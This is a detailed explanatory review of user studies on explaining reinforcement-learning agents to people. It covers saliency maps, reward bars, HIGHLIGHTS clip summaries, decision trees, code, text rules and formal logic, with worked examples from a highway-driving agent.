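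The bars changed how people made their predictions. Many tried to imagine the bars for each possible attack, then picked the attack with the best bars. People who saw only bars did this at an average of 3.5 of the 14 decisions, while people who saw only maps did the equivalent with maps at 1.0. In the group with both formats, 91% of these imagined explanations involved the bars alone. People who saw only bars also referred less often to what was on the game map. Imagining the bars is a sensible strategy if a person can estimate them correctly, but Anderson and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent.

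### The cost of seeing both

The participants who saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote the best descriptions, but they also ran out of time most often. All participants had twelve minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. Anderson and colleagues reported in 2019 that the group with both formats ran out of time 17 times, or on about 4% of decisions, compared with 10 times, or less than 1%, for the other three groups combined.

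At three decisions, the group with both formats predicted worst and the group with no explanation predicted best. One participant with no explanation got one of these right by noting that the target had the lowest health of any enemy. A participant with both formats chose the wrong object after trying to combine the agent's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and a supposed preference for healthier targets.

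People who saw both formats took longer at every decision than the extra time for maps plus the extra time for bars would predict. The two formats may interfere with each other, but the 2020 article points out that the groups also saw different numbers of maps. People who saw only maps had one row of them, for the action the agent chose, while people with both formats had up to four rows and may have taken longer because they had more to read. A researcher would have to give both groups the same maps to separate the two causes.

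Bars were also demanding on their own. Among people who saw an explanation, those with bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those with only maps (p = .007). This measure is self-reported, but it is consistent with the timing data.

Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people open an explanation only when they want one. This seems right, and it agrees with the principle of being iterative, but people may not realise that they need help. Someone who is sure that the agent will rescue the city has no reason to open an explanation until the agent attacks the fort. Another way to reduce the reading is to explain fewer decisions, and later researchers combined saliency maps or reward bars with selected clips of an agent's behaviour.

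### Other tests of saliency maps

Saliency maps did better in a test that suited them. Greydanus and colleagues trained two agents to play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of the screen. For one agent, the hints encoded the move an expert agent would make, and the agent learned to rely on them. For the other, the hints were random, so it had to learn from the game itself. Both played well, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching.

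They then showed videos of the two agents to 31 students, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the sound agent | 11 | 18 |
| Chose the agent that relied on hints | 15 | 8 |
| Couldn't tell | 5 | 5 |

With the maps, 21 of the 31 also identified the hint pixels as the main thing the faulty agent relied on. This is encouraging, because someone who watched only the videos had almost no way to find the fault. But everyone saw the versions in the same order, so a second viewing might have helped even without the maps, and Greydanus and colleagues don't report a significance test. The fault was also ideal for a heat map to reveal, because the hint pixels occupied a fixed place on the screen and no sound strategy would depend on them. A heat map couldn't pinpoint a fault such as a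 car taking too many risks, because that fault has no particular location on the road.

In a prediction test, Iyer and colleagues found almost no difference between showing people saliency maps and showing them screenshots. Their 40 participants watched clips of an agent playing Ms. Pacman that stopped just before an important move. Half then saw three screenshots from each clip, and the other half saw saliency maps of the same three moments. The group with maps predicted the next move correctly 58.0% of the time, and the group with screenshots 56.5%.

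The maps may still have been useful. They replaced the screenshots instead of adding to them, left out the walls of the maze, and made it hard to tell different kinds of objects apart. The group with maps therefore did equally well with less information about the game. With only 20 people in each group, the study could also have missed a difference of several points. A third group with both screenshots and maps would have better tested whether the maps add anything.

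As in the strategy game, the results varied between situations. In one clip, Ms. Pacman could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Of the people who saw screenshots, 75% expected her to go for the cherry, as a human player might. The maps emphasised the pellets, and 60% of the people who saw them correctly predicted that she would continue down. The map group did significantly better on this clip and one other, and the screenshot group on a third. Maps may be most useful when an agent departs from what a sensible player would do, although two clips out of ten are weak evidence for that.

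Saliency maps seem to give people modest help in predicting an image classifier's answers. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a classifier would recognise the cat or horse in a new photograph. Everyone first studied 12 similar photographs and the classifier's answers. People who also saw saliency maps for those examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = .045). Both groups were about equally confident in their predictions.

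The maps also affected what people thought the classifier relied on. With maps, 84% of the features they named were ones a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 55% without. They also mentioned colour and background less often. A classifier may well depend on general properties of a photograph, such as its contrast, but a heat map can't highlight those. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps might lead people to give such properties too little weight. For agents, a more recent comparison is the 2025 test of goal identification by Towers and colleagues, which included saliency maps.

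### Stories that nobody has tested

Saliency maps can mislead experts too. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence, in 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three of the 46 (7%) came with any further evidence, and none of the eight from Greydanus and colleagues' paper did.

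Some claims would be hard to test. One paper stated that an agent had noticed a diver on the screen but misunderstood it as an enemy. No experiment could prove this claim wrong unless someone defined what misunderstanding would mean for this agent.

Atrey and colleagues drew three plausible claims from saliency maps and tested them in versions of Atari games whose objects they could rearrange. The first concerned Breakout, where strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The tunnel can appear bright on a saliency map, and the claim was that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel in a different place should be just as bright. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways or reflected the scene, the brightness changed, so it depended at least partly on where the tunnel was.

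The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The saliency maps often highlighted the on-screen score as brightly as the player's character, which suggests that the agent uses the score as a guide. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, for example by replacing it with random numbers. These changes made the agent play worse but hardly changed the maps. The agent was sensitive to the score, as the maps indicated, but a viewer couldn't tell from the maps whether it was playing well or failing.

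In the third test, the pattern itself was not real. The researchers thought enemies in Amidar looked brighter when they were close to the player, which would make sense if the agent had learned to avoid them. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed no meaningful relationship between brightness and distance, and neither did an experiment in which the researchers moved the enemies.

These tests used one trained agent for each game, so they don't refute what other researchers claimed about different agents. They do show that a convincing interpretation of a map can be false, and that nothing in the map shows when it is. The hint-pixel experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers had planted the fault and knew where it was, and the maps revealed it in all three games they tried. So a map can correctly show where an agent is sensitive, but problems arise when someone infers from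 it why the agent is sensitive there or what it is trying to do.

Non-experts are probably at least as likely to make that inference. Anderson and colleagues' tutorial told participants that saliency maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The comparison is easy to grasp, but we assume that a human driver who stares at a truck has a reason, and a bright patch on a map doesn't justify the same assumption about an AI.

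Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by changing the game. Researchers with a simulator can do this, but a passenger can't take the truck off the road to find out whether the car would still change lanes. If the map was made by removing whole objects, however, the program that made it has already run the agent without the truck and could show the passenger what the car would have done.

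## Selected clips and images of the agent's behaviour

Most of what an agent does isn't worth watching. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. They point out that people reviewing long recordings may give up or stop paying attention before they reach anything important. No one could watch the agent in every possible situation either.

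A policy summary shows a small set of states or clips instead. Amir and Amir compare it to the highlights videos that sports scouts use to judge players, except that a policy summary should include failures as well as successes. Five clips of the highway car on an empty road would be accurate, but they wouldn't help a passenger predict what the car does behind a slow truck.

### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

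HIGHLIGHTS is an algorithm that runs an agent in a simulator, scores the importance of each state and keeps the k states with the highest scores, along with what happened just before and after each one. Amir and Amir tested it on agents that played Ms. Pacman, with k set to 5. The procedure was:

1. Run the agent one step at a time, always keeping the latest 40 states in memory.
2. Calculate the importance of each new state from the agent's Q-values.
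3. Add the state to the summary if there are fewer than five clips, or if it is more important than the least important one there, which it then replaces.
4. Let the agent play on for ten steps, then save the 40 states in memory as a clip. This shows 29 states before the important one and ten after it.
5. After adding a state, wait 50 steps before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.
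6. Stop after 50 games.

The viewer sees 200 states from 50 games. The clips include the surrounding states because a single moment is hard to interpret. The algorithm ignores any more important state that turns up during the 50-step wait, but this probably matters little over 50 games, since similar situations come up again.

### Two ways to measure importance

Amir and Amir define the importance of a state as the gap between the agent's best and worst options:

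I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

A high value means a mistake would make the outcome much worse. Choosing between two city streets is unimportant if the driver would arrive at about the same time either way, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, found that this formula worked poorly on the Atari version of the game, which has nine actions instead of four. Some of the nine overlap, such as "left" and "up-left", and two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions. An agent that rarely tries an action has little experience from which to estimate its Q-value, so the lowest Q-value can be almost any number. They used the gap between the best and second-best actions instead:

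I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − second-highestₐ Q(s, a)

The two formulas can yield different moments, as three states of the highway car show. In the first two states, the car is in the right lane at its top speed, so trying to speed up has no effect.

| State | Best action | Second best | Worst | Max − min | Max − second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | Carry on, 3.26 | Speed up, 3.26 | Slow down, 3.10 | 0.16 | 0 |
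| Clear road ahead, van alongside | Carry on, 3.26 | Speed up, 3.26 | Move left and crash, −0.55 | 3.81 | 0 |
| Close behind a truck, middle lane clear | Move left, 2.47 | Carry on, 1.17 | Speed up and crash, −0.66 | 3.13 | 1.30 |

If there is room for only one clip, the first formula selects the clip with the van, because moving left would cause a crash. That clip would show the car driving straight on, so a viewer might wonder why it was chosen. The second formula selects the clip with the truck, because one action there is much better than all the others.

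The second formula also has a weakness. If two actions have the same effect and the agent has learned both well, the gap between them is zero, however bad the other actions are. This is why the van scores zero here, and moves with overlapping effects could hide an important moment in Ms. Pacman in the same way.

A summary can also fill up with near-duplicates. If the highway car passes a hundred vans, a summary with two clips might show two vans and no truck. Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary. A second van can then replace only the first van, and a truck already in the summary stays. To measure similarity, Huber and colleagues compared screens pixel by pixel. This is simple, but two screens can differ in many pixels even when the player faces the same problem in both.

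### Whether well-chosen clips help

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and they averaged scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents each time they picked the better agent. In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips of random moments, and clips from the start of play, which is what someone would see by watching until they ran out of time.

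People chose correctly most often with the HIGHLIGHTS clips. Their odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 2.4 times as high as with random clips and 12 times as high as with the opening clips. An increase of 2.4 times would take someone from 60% right to about 78%. The opening clips were especially misleading for the pair of agents that should have been easiest to tell apart. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and participants often called its play risky.

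In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better still on the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. Participants often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent, which is a sensible clue, but one clip doesn't show how often that agent gets caught.

Huber and colleagues repeated the comparison with agents based on neural networks and also tested what people understood about each agent's strategy. One agent tried to score as many points as possible. Another earned rewards only for eating power pills, which let Pacman eat the ghosts for a short time. The third was like the first but lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

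The researchers recruited 133 people online and split them into four groups of 33 or 34. Each group saw five clips per agent, either chosen at random or selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without saliency maps. Participants picked up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in words. Later they judged which of two agents was better. For the agent that pursued power pills, participants gained a point for picking the power pills or Pacman and lost one for picking anything else.

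| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Average score for important objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |

Among people who saw no maps, those with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did significantly better at choosing agents (p = .014) and picking objects (p = .008). Among people who saw maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips clearly improved the object scores (p < .001), but the small gain in choosing agents could easily be due to chance.

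### Adding saliency maps to the clips

The maps made much less difference than the choice of clips. They may have helped people who saw random clips choose the better agent (p = .062) and people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips describe the agents' strategies (p = .088), but neither result was significant.

Among people shown random clips, those who also saw maps scored only half as well at picking important objects as those who did not. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement, which gave a p-value of .965. A test for harm would have given about .035, but nobody planned one, so this is only a reason to look for harm in future studies.

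People seemed to learn different things from clips and maps. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were more likely to identify what an agent was trying to get, such as power pills. Those who saw maps were more likely to notice that the agents relied mainly on the area immediately around Pacman. This suggests the two could complement each other if people could read the maps.

Many participants apparently couldn't use the green highlighting, or didn't try. Fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave for their answers mentioned it. One participant wanted it to be bigger, and another said it "came with somewhat of a learning curve". Highlighting spread across the screen meant that the agent hadn't yet learned which information mattered, but some people in pilot studies thought it was the sign of a good agent, because the agent seemed to be considering more information.

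Video probably made this worse, since the highlighting moves while the viewer is trying to follow the game. In a short 2022 version of the article, *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber and colleagues also note that viewers have to work out how a highlighted part of the screen affects the agent's long-term plans, a step that maps of image classifiers don't require. Participants with AI training chose agents more accurately with maps than without, but each group had only four or five such participants.

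Huber and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of which decisions to explain can matter more than the explanations. This is also relevant to studies that explain single decisions, such as Anderson and colleagues' study of the strategy game.

### Adding reward bars, and losing the video

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tried reward bars in place of maps. In a two-by-two design, participants saw either important states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or states sampled at random from the agent's play, which favours frequent ones, and saw them with or without reward bars. One experiment used the highway simulator and the other Ms. Pacman. After screening out inattentive participants, the researchers had 127 people in the first and 159 in the second, an average of about 32 and 40 per group.

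The highway agents had different priorities because they earned different rewards:

| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent between them. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time.

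In both experiments, people who saw bars ranked the priorities significantly more accurately than people who didn't. Choosing important states helped on its own in Ms. Pacman (p = .002) but not on the highway, perhaps because a highway agent has less variety in what it can do. Combining important states with bars did no better than combining frequent states with bars. Septon and colleagues report p-values but no standardised effect sizes, so the size of the benefits is hard to judge.

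They do give percentages for some of the harder questions. One was about Fast and Furious, which earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes:

| | Frequent states | Important states |
|---|---|---|
| Video without bars | 18% right | 26% right |
| Still images with bars | 44% right | 55% right |

Without bars, people did worse than they would have by guessing. They may have chosen the wrong answer because a lane change is easier to spot in a short clip than a change in speed. Showing important states seems to have helped a little here, but the margins of error overlap.

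The table also shows that the groups differed in two ways. Reward bars change from one state to the next, so the researchers showed each set of bars beside a still image instead of a video. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of adding bars from the effect of removing movement. People with bars did better even though they couldn't see what happened before and after each moment, but the still images may also have given them more time to think. A fairer test would show stills to everyone.

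The task also suited the bars, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Participants had to identify which rewards an agent put first, which is close to what the bars display. In Ms. Pacman, the agent trained with unweighted rewards concentrated on ordinary pills, which were worth the least individually, because the maze is full of them. This meant the researchers couldn't infer the agents' priorities from the rewards, so they based the correct answers on the agents' actions and Q-values. The bars display Q-values, so they showed participants part of that evidence.

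### Charts and written answers for teams of robots

A chart can replace video altogether. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, summarised search-and-rescue missions in which several robots cooperate. Their program describes each situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a robot has found the victim, and then finds the most probable sequence of situations from start to finish. It presents the completed tasks in a chart like this one:

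| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Rescues victim | | Fights fire |
| Ground robot 1 | | Removes obstacle | |
| Ground robot 2 | Rescues victim | Removes obstacle | |

The researchers compared these charts with animations of the same sequences. They recruited 116 adults through university mailing lists and didn't exclude people with AI training. Each person answered two questions using charts and two using animations. Participants averaged 1.8 correct answers out of two with charts and 0.9 with animations. But their ratings of the two formats differed significantly on only one of seven measures.

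One question asked which robots were needed to remove an obstacle. Chart readers can find the answer in a column, whereas animation viewers have to notice the moment and remember it. Charts are clearly better for looking up who did what. To test whether they also help people understand the policy, the researchers would have had to ask about a mission the chart didn't show.

The participants also read answers to questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" and "Why don't the ground robots remove the obstacle here?" An older method, designed for single agents, finds the shortest logical rule that separates the situations in which an action happens from the rest. With several robots, the rule includes irrelevant details. Its answer about the drone included whether a ground robot had detected a fire, but left out that the drone needs a ground robot's help.

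Boggess and colleagues' version uses only the robots and facts relevant to the task. It can also handle larger teams. For 19 warehouse robots, it produced an answer to a "when" question in under four seconds, while the older method hadn't finished after an hour. On average, people answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with the new explanations and 2.3 with the old ones. However, a designer has to specify which robots each task requires, so the method can't reveal a requirement that nobody knew about.

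### What summaries leave out

A summary of important moments omits ordinary behaviour. Someone who sees the highway car in five difficult situations learns little about the rest of the journey and may conclude that the car is always in trouble. Amir and Amir warn that people can give too much weight to particular events, and recommend telling them how likely each situation is. A caption such as "This happens about once in 200 trips" might be enough.

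Showing important moments can also make two agents look more alike than they are. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability may face the same critical situations and handle them similarly. To help someone choose between two agents, it may be better to show situations where the agents would act differently, as Amir and Amir also suggested.

Rare failures are harder to show, because an algorithm can only select from the games it has recorded. If an agent fails badly in one game out of 1,000, a sample of 50 games has a 5% chance of including the failure. With 2,000 games, the number of highway runs that Septon and colleagues recorded, the chance rises to about 86%. A recorded failure must also score highly enough to enter the summary, and the score depends on the agent's own Q-values. An agent that hasn't learned that a situation is dangerous may rate all its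 options there as equally good, so HIGHLIGHTS would leave out the moment that a passenger most needs to see.

Other methods look for weaknesses more directly. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that large gaps between Q-values tend to pick out an agent's best performance, and proposes further criteria meant to show its limitations too, such as moments when the agent is undecided between actions. Saulières describes a method that starts the agent from selected states and records what it does, to show how it might behave when conditions differ from those in training. The agent no longer has to reach a dangerous situation by itself, but someone still has to select the right states.

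Clips also don't show why the agent acts as it does. When a clip shows Pacman heading for a power pill, the viewer has to decide whether it is trying to get the pill, eat the ghosts afterwards, or escape from a ghost. More clips can rule out some explanations, but Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) note in *SySLLM* that people can watch only a limited number and have to find the patterns themselves.

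Clips also require behaviour that can be seen. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers summaries unsuitable for agents such as personal assistants, whose tasks aren't visual. That seems too strong, since a chart of completed tasks could describe an assistant's work as well as it could describe a robot's.

Written summaries may avoid some of these problems. Admoni and colleagues converted 50 runs of each agent in a small grid world into text and had a language model describe the patterns. Participants preferred these descriptions to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and identified agents at least as well with them. Descriptions can also cover ordinary behaviour. One gave 15 to 25 steps as an agent's usual finishing time, and the measured average was about 20. But the text will omit any failure that doesn't occur in the 50 runs, and a language model can describe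 behaviour that never happened.

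## Decision trees, rules, programs and the same policy in text

A decision tree covers every state, including those that a summary of an agent's past games would leave out because they never occurred. A reader starts at the top, answers yes-or-no questions about the state and follows the branches to an action. The ends of the branches are called leaves, and the tree's depth is the largest number of questions on any path. A program can rewrite a tree as code or sentences without changing the rules, so researchers can use trees to compare formats while keeping the content the same.

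### From a neural network to a small tree

Most methods train a tree to copy a network. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Run the network and record each state it meets, along with the action it chooses there.
2. Fit a tree of limited size that predicts the action from the state.
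3. Let the tree control the agent, and record the states it gets into.
4. Look up what the network would have done in those states, add the results to the data and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.

Steps 3 and 4 are needed because a small tree makes mistakes that lead to states the network rarely visits. A network that drives well may never end up two metres behind a truck, so its recordings contain no examples of how to recover. When Kohler and colleagues left these steps out, the copies did worse on both simple control tasks and simulated robots.

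Some versions also give each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's expected total future reward from state s. For an agent that always picks its highest Q-value, this is the same as Amir and Amir's measure of a state's importance. The tree therefore copies the network most closely in states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward, and less closely where mistakes matter little, such as on an empty road.

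Researchers judge the copy by its fidelity, the percentage of states in which it chooses the same action as the network. A copy with higher fidelity can still play worse. In one of *ReShap*'s tests, a spacecraft-landing game, a tree agreed with the network in 78% of states and a set of equations agreed in 73%. But the tree scored 46% of what the network did, while the equations scored 198%.

Another approach is to train a tree directly. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, used a tree with soft questions, which can be answered "73% yes". Suppose a question is whether the gap to the vehicle ahead is under 30 metres:

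strength of "yes" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(30 − gap)))

With α set to 0.2, a gap of 25 metres gives 0.73, so the "yes" branch gets 73% of the weight and the "no" branch 27%. Small changes to the threshold change the output only slightly, so reinforcement learning can adjust the threshold gradually. After training, a program replaces the soft questions with ordinary yes-or-no questions. The resulting tree is easy to read, but it may act differently from the trained tree in borderline cases.

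### One driving policy in three formats

Here is an invented policy for the highway car. A lane is "clear" if it exists and has no vehicle close enough to hit. As a tree:

```
          Is a vehicle less than 30 m ahead?
              /                     \
            yes                      no
            /                          \
   Is the left lane clear?          SPEED UP
       /           \
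     yes            no
     /                \
MOVE LEFT     Is the right lane clear?
                  /           \
                yes            no
                /                \
          MOVE RIGHT          SLOW DOWN
```

As code:

```
if gap_ahead < 30:
    if left_clear:
        move_left()
    else if right_clear:
        move_right()
    else:
        slow_down()
else:
    speed_up()
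```

As sentences that a program could produce by filling in a template:

- If a vehicle is less than 30 m ahead and the left lane is clear, the car moves left.
- If a vehicle is less than 30 m ahead and the left lane is not clear and the right lane is clear, the car moves right.
- If a vehicle is less than 30 m ahead and the left lane is not clear and the right lane is not clear, the car slows down.
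- If no vehicle is less than 30 m ahead, the car speeds up.

The tree has three questions, but the sentences have nine conditions because each one repeats the questions that lead to its leaf. The difference grows quickly with depth. A full tree of depth d has 2^d − 1 questions, and its sentences have d × 2^d conditions. At depth 3 there are 7 questions and 24 conditions, and at depth 5 there are 31 questions and 160 conditions.

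A person could write a much shorter version: "If a vehicle is close ahead, the car moves left if it can, otherwise right if it can, and otherwise slows down. If the road is free, it speeds up." This is easier to read, but it omits what counts as close.

### An experiment with four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, compared formats like these in a study of 231 people recruited online. All the explanations came from one decision tree for driving a car on a three-lane highway. Each participant saw the tree, if-else code, basic text from a template, or a simplified text with indentation and plainer wording.

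Participants first watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached the finish line or crashed. They then watched four eight-second clips and, after each one, chose the car's next sequence of actions from five options, including "none of the above", and rated their confidence. Next they repeated the four tasks with the explanation. Finally, they filled in a questionnaire about the explanation.

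The researchers combined accuracy and confidence in one score:

score = Σ cₐδₐ − Σ c_bδ_b

Each sum covers the four questions. The confidence rating c runs from 0.2 ("not confident at all") to 1 ("extremely confident"), and δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The article's definitions are inconsistent. They assign the subscript a to confidence *after* the explanation but to correctness *before* it, and do the reverse for b. Taken literally, that would multiply a person's confidence in the second answer by whether the first one was right. The formula only makes sense if a means "after" and b means "before" throughout, which also fits the article's description of the score as a difference between weighted predictions. For example:

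| Question | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, confidence 0.6: +0.6 | Right, confidence 0.8: +0.8 |
| 2 | Wrong, confidence 0.6: −0.6 | Right, confidence 0.8: +0.8 |
| 3 | Wrong, confidence 0.4: −0.4 | Right, confidence 0.6: +0.6 |
| 4 | Wrong, confidence 0.8: −0.8 | Wrong, confidence 0.4: −0.4 |
| Total | −1.2 | +1.8 |

This person's score is 1.8 − (−1.2) = 3.0, on a scale from −8 to 8. But people can raise their score without getting any more answers right. Someone who gives the same three wrong answers twice, and whose confidence in them falls from 0.8 to 0.2, gains 1.8 points. Knowing when you don't understand the car is useful, but it isn't the same as being able to predict what it will do. The number of right answers is easier to interpret.

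On that measure, the tree had the largest advantage over the text versions. People who saw the tree got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people who saw the simplified text (p < .001), and about 1.1 more than people who saw the basic text (p < .01). Their weighted scores were also 2.5 points higher than those of the simplified-text group (p < .001), while people who saw the code scored 1.4 points higher than that group (p < .05).

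Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree (p < .05) or the code (p < .001), one of several cases in this field where ratings don't match scores. On ease of use, people rated the tree and both texts above the code, but Tambwekar and Gombolay report no difference between the tree and the texts. One participant called the code "functionally useless". Format had no significant effect on trust.

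Watching the car crash gave people a worse attitude to the explained agent, but it didn't affect their other ratings or their prediction scores.

The study's main weakness is that no group answered the questions twice without an explanation. People may improve on a second attempt from practice alone. Practice should help all four groups about equally, so it probably doesn't account for the tree's lead over text. But without such a comparison group, nobody can tell how much any of the formats helped. The simplified text may even have made people do worse than they would have after just seeing the clips again.

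### Whether trees help people with no computing experience

Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience, so the study is mostly about non-experts, but its results for them are hard to interpret. Tambwekar and Gombolay found that the tree's advantage over simplified text on the weighted score was an estimated 2.16 points smaller for people with little computer science experience (p < .001). The advantage of code over simplified text was also smaller for them, by 1.44 points (p < .05).

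How much of the advantage less experienced participants kept depends on what the reported figures mean. In this kind of statistical model, the 2.5-point advantage may apply only to a reference group. If that group was the experienced participants, the advantage for everyone else was about 0.4 points for the tree and zero for the code. If 2.5 is the average for all participants, inexperienced people kept most of the benefit. If 2.16 is the change for each step on the four-point experience scale, the tree may have been worse than text for the least experienced. The article doesn't give each group's average score, which would show which interpretation is correct.

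If the tree's lead of 1.3 right answers is an average over all participants, it probably did not come only from those with experience. They made up a fifth of the sample, so even four extra right answers each would have raised the average by only 0.8, and the rest would have had to come from people without experience. But each format had only about a dozen experienced participants, so the comparison between them and everyone else is unreliable.

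A tree seems worth trying with non-experts if they get some help reading it. One participant who struggled with the tree wanted animated instructions on the video to show the rules. Highlighting the path through the tree for one example would be an easy way to do something similar.

### The same rule in different words

Text can vary a lot even when its meaning doesn't. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, tested different logical forms of the same rules, all written in English as indented lists. A rule for changing lanes illustrates the kinds of difference involved:

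| Form | "The car moves left when ..." |
|---|---|
| List of alternatives | no vehicle is on its left and one is in front, or no vehicle is on its left and one is on its right |
| List of requirements | no vehicle is on its left, and one is in front or on its right |
| Negated group | neither of these is true: a vehicle is on its left; there is no vehicle in front or on its right |

Researchers in several fields have assumed that the list of alternatives, known as disjunctive normal form, is the easiest to understand. Booth and colleagues compared eight forms, using rules for highway driving, emergency triage and a hand game. Participants answered 60 questions about whether an agent would take a certain action in a given situation. Some agents were deliberately bad, such as a car that moved left when there was a vehicle on its left, so participants had to read the rules and couldn't rely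 on what a sensible driver would do.

The list of alternatives was not significantly easier than the other forms, but comprehension did depend on the length of the rule, the use of negated groups and the subject. The researchers had planned to test two more forms but dropped them after pilot studies, because the rules became so long that people were unwilling to work through them.

Decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid, were not tested in either experiment but may be better than any of these formats. Booth and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Huysmans and co-workers in which 51 non-experts used rules for judging credit applications. Tables did better than trees or written rules on a mixture of accuracy, speed and confidence. Two other studies, which tested experts and compared only trees and rules, favoured trees.

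### Checking what a set of rules allows

Working out what a set of rules guarantees is harder than applying it once. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 adults the harder task. Thirteen were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques engineers use to specify and check systems. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true and when. For example, a rule might require an agent to reach a flag between steps 5 and 20 and never to enter an opponent's square.

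Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game and a set of such rules, written as a formula, as indented English or as a tree. They had to judge whether *every* plan that obeyed the rules would win for the blue team. If not, they had to say whether the rules were impossible to satisfy or allowed blue to lose. They earned extra money for correct answers.

On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who approved everything without reading it could have expected 50%. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred English. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the advantage of trees in the driving study, because following one path through a tree doesn't involve considering every possible plan.

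People tended to approve the rules. They were usually right when the rules were valid, and usually wrong when the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. This is the worst kind of error for safety, since someone who traces one safe overtaking manoeuvre through the highway car's tree could easily conclude that the car is safe in general. People familiar with formal methods were more accurate, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

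Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal rules were interpretable. None had tested the claim by asking anyone other than its authors to interpret its rules.

### How size and depth affect readability

Many researchers use a tree's size as a substitute for testing it with people. A smaller tree is probably better, other things being equal, but extra depth adds much more work to reading the whole policy than to predicting one action. In a full tree of depth 5, predicting one action takes 5 questions, while reading the whole policy takes 31. A sixth level adds one question to the first task and 32 to the second. A passenger who wants to know about one manoeuvre can therefore use a deep tree that would be far too long to read for a passenger deciding whether to ride again.

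Kohler and colleagues propose measuring both tasks without human participants. They rewrite each policy as plain code, one operation at a time, then record how long a computer takes to choose an action and how many bytes the code occupies. They produced about 40,000 policies and applied this approach to trees, equations and small neural networks. Trees looked more interpretable than networks when measured by time, but networks could look better by size. No type of policy gave the best balance of simplicity and performance on every task. In an Atari game whose state had 180 numbers, none of the simple policies reached the researchers' pass mark, so a small tree that performs well enough may not always be available.

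The time a computer takes to run a policy is a doubtful measure of the effort a person needs to follow it. One of Kohler and colleagues' example policies, for a car trying to climb a hill, calculates three sums and picks the action with the largest. The first sum is 0.969 × position − 30.830 × speed + 0.575. The code is short and runs almost instantly, but most people couldn't do the arithmetic in their heads or explain what 30.830 represents. Kohler and colleagues note that their results agree with earlier user studies, for instance in ranking trees above networks. This agreement is weak support for using running time, since many other measures would produce the same ranking.

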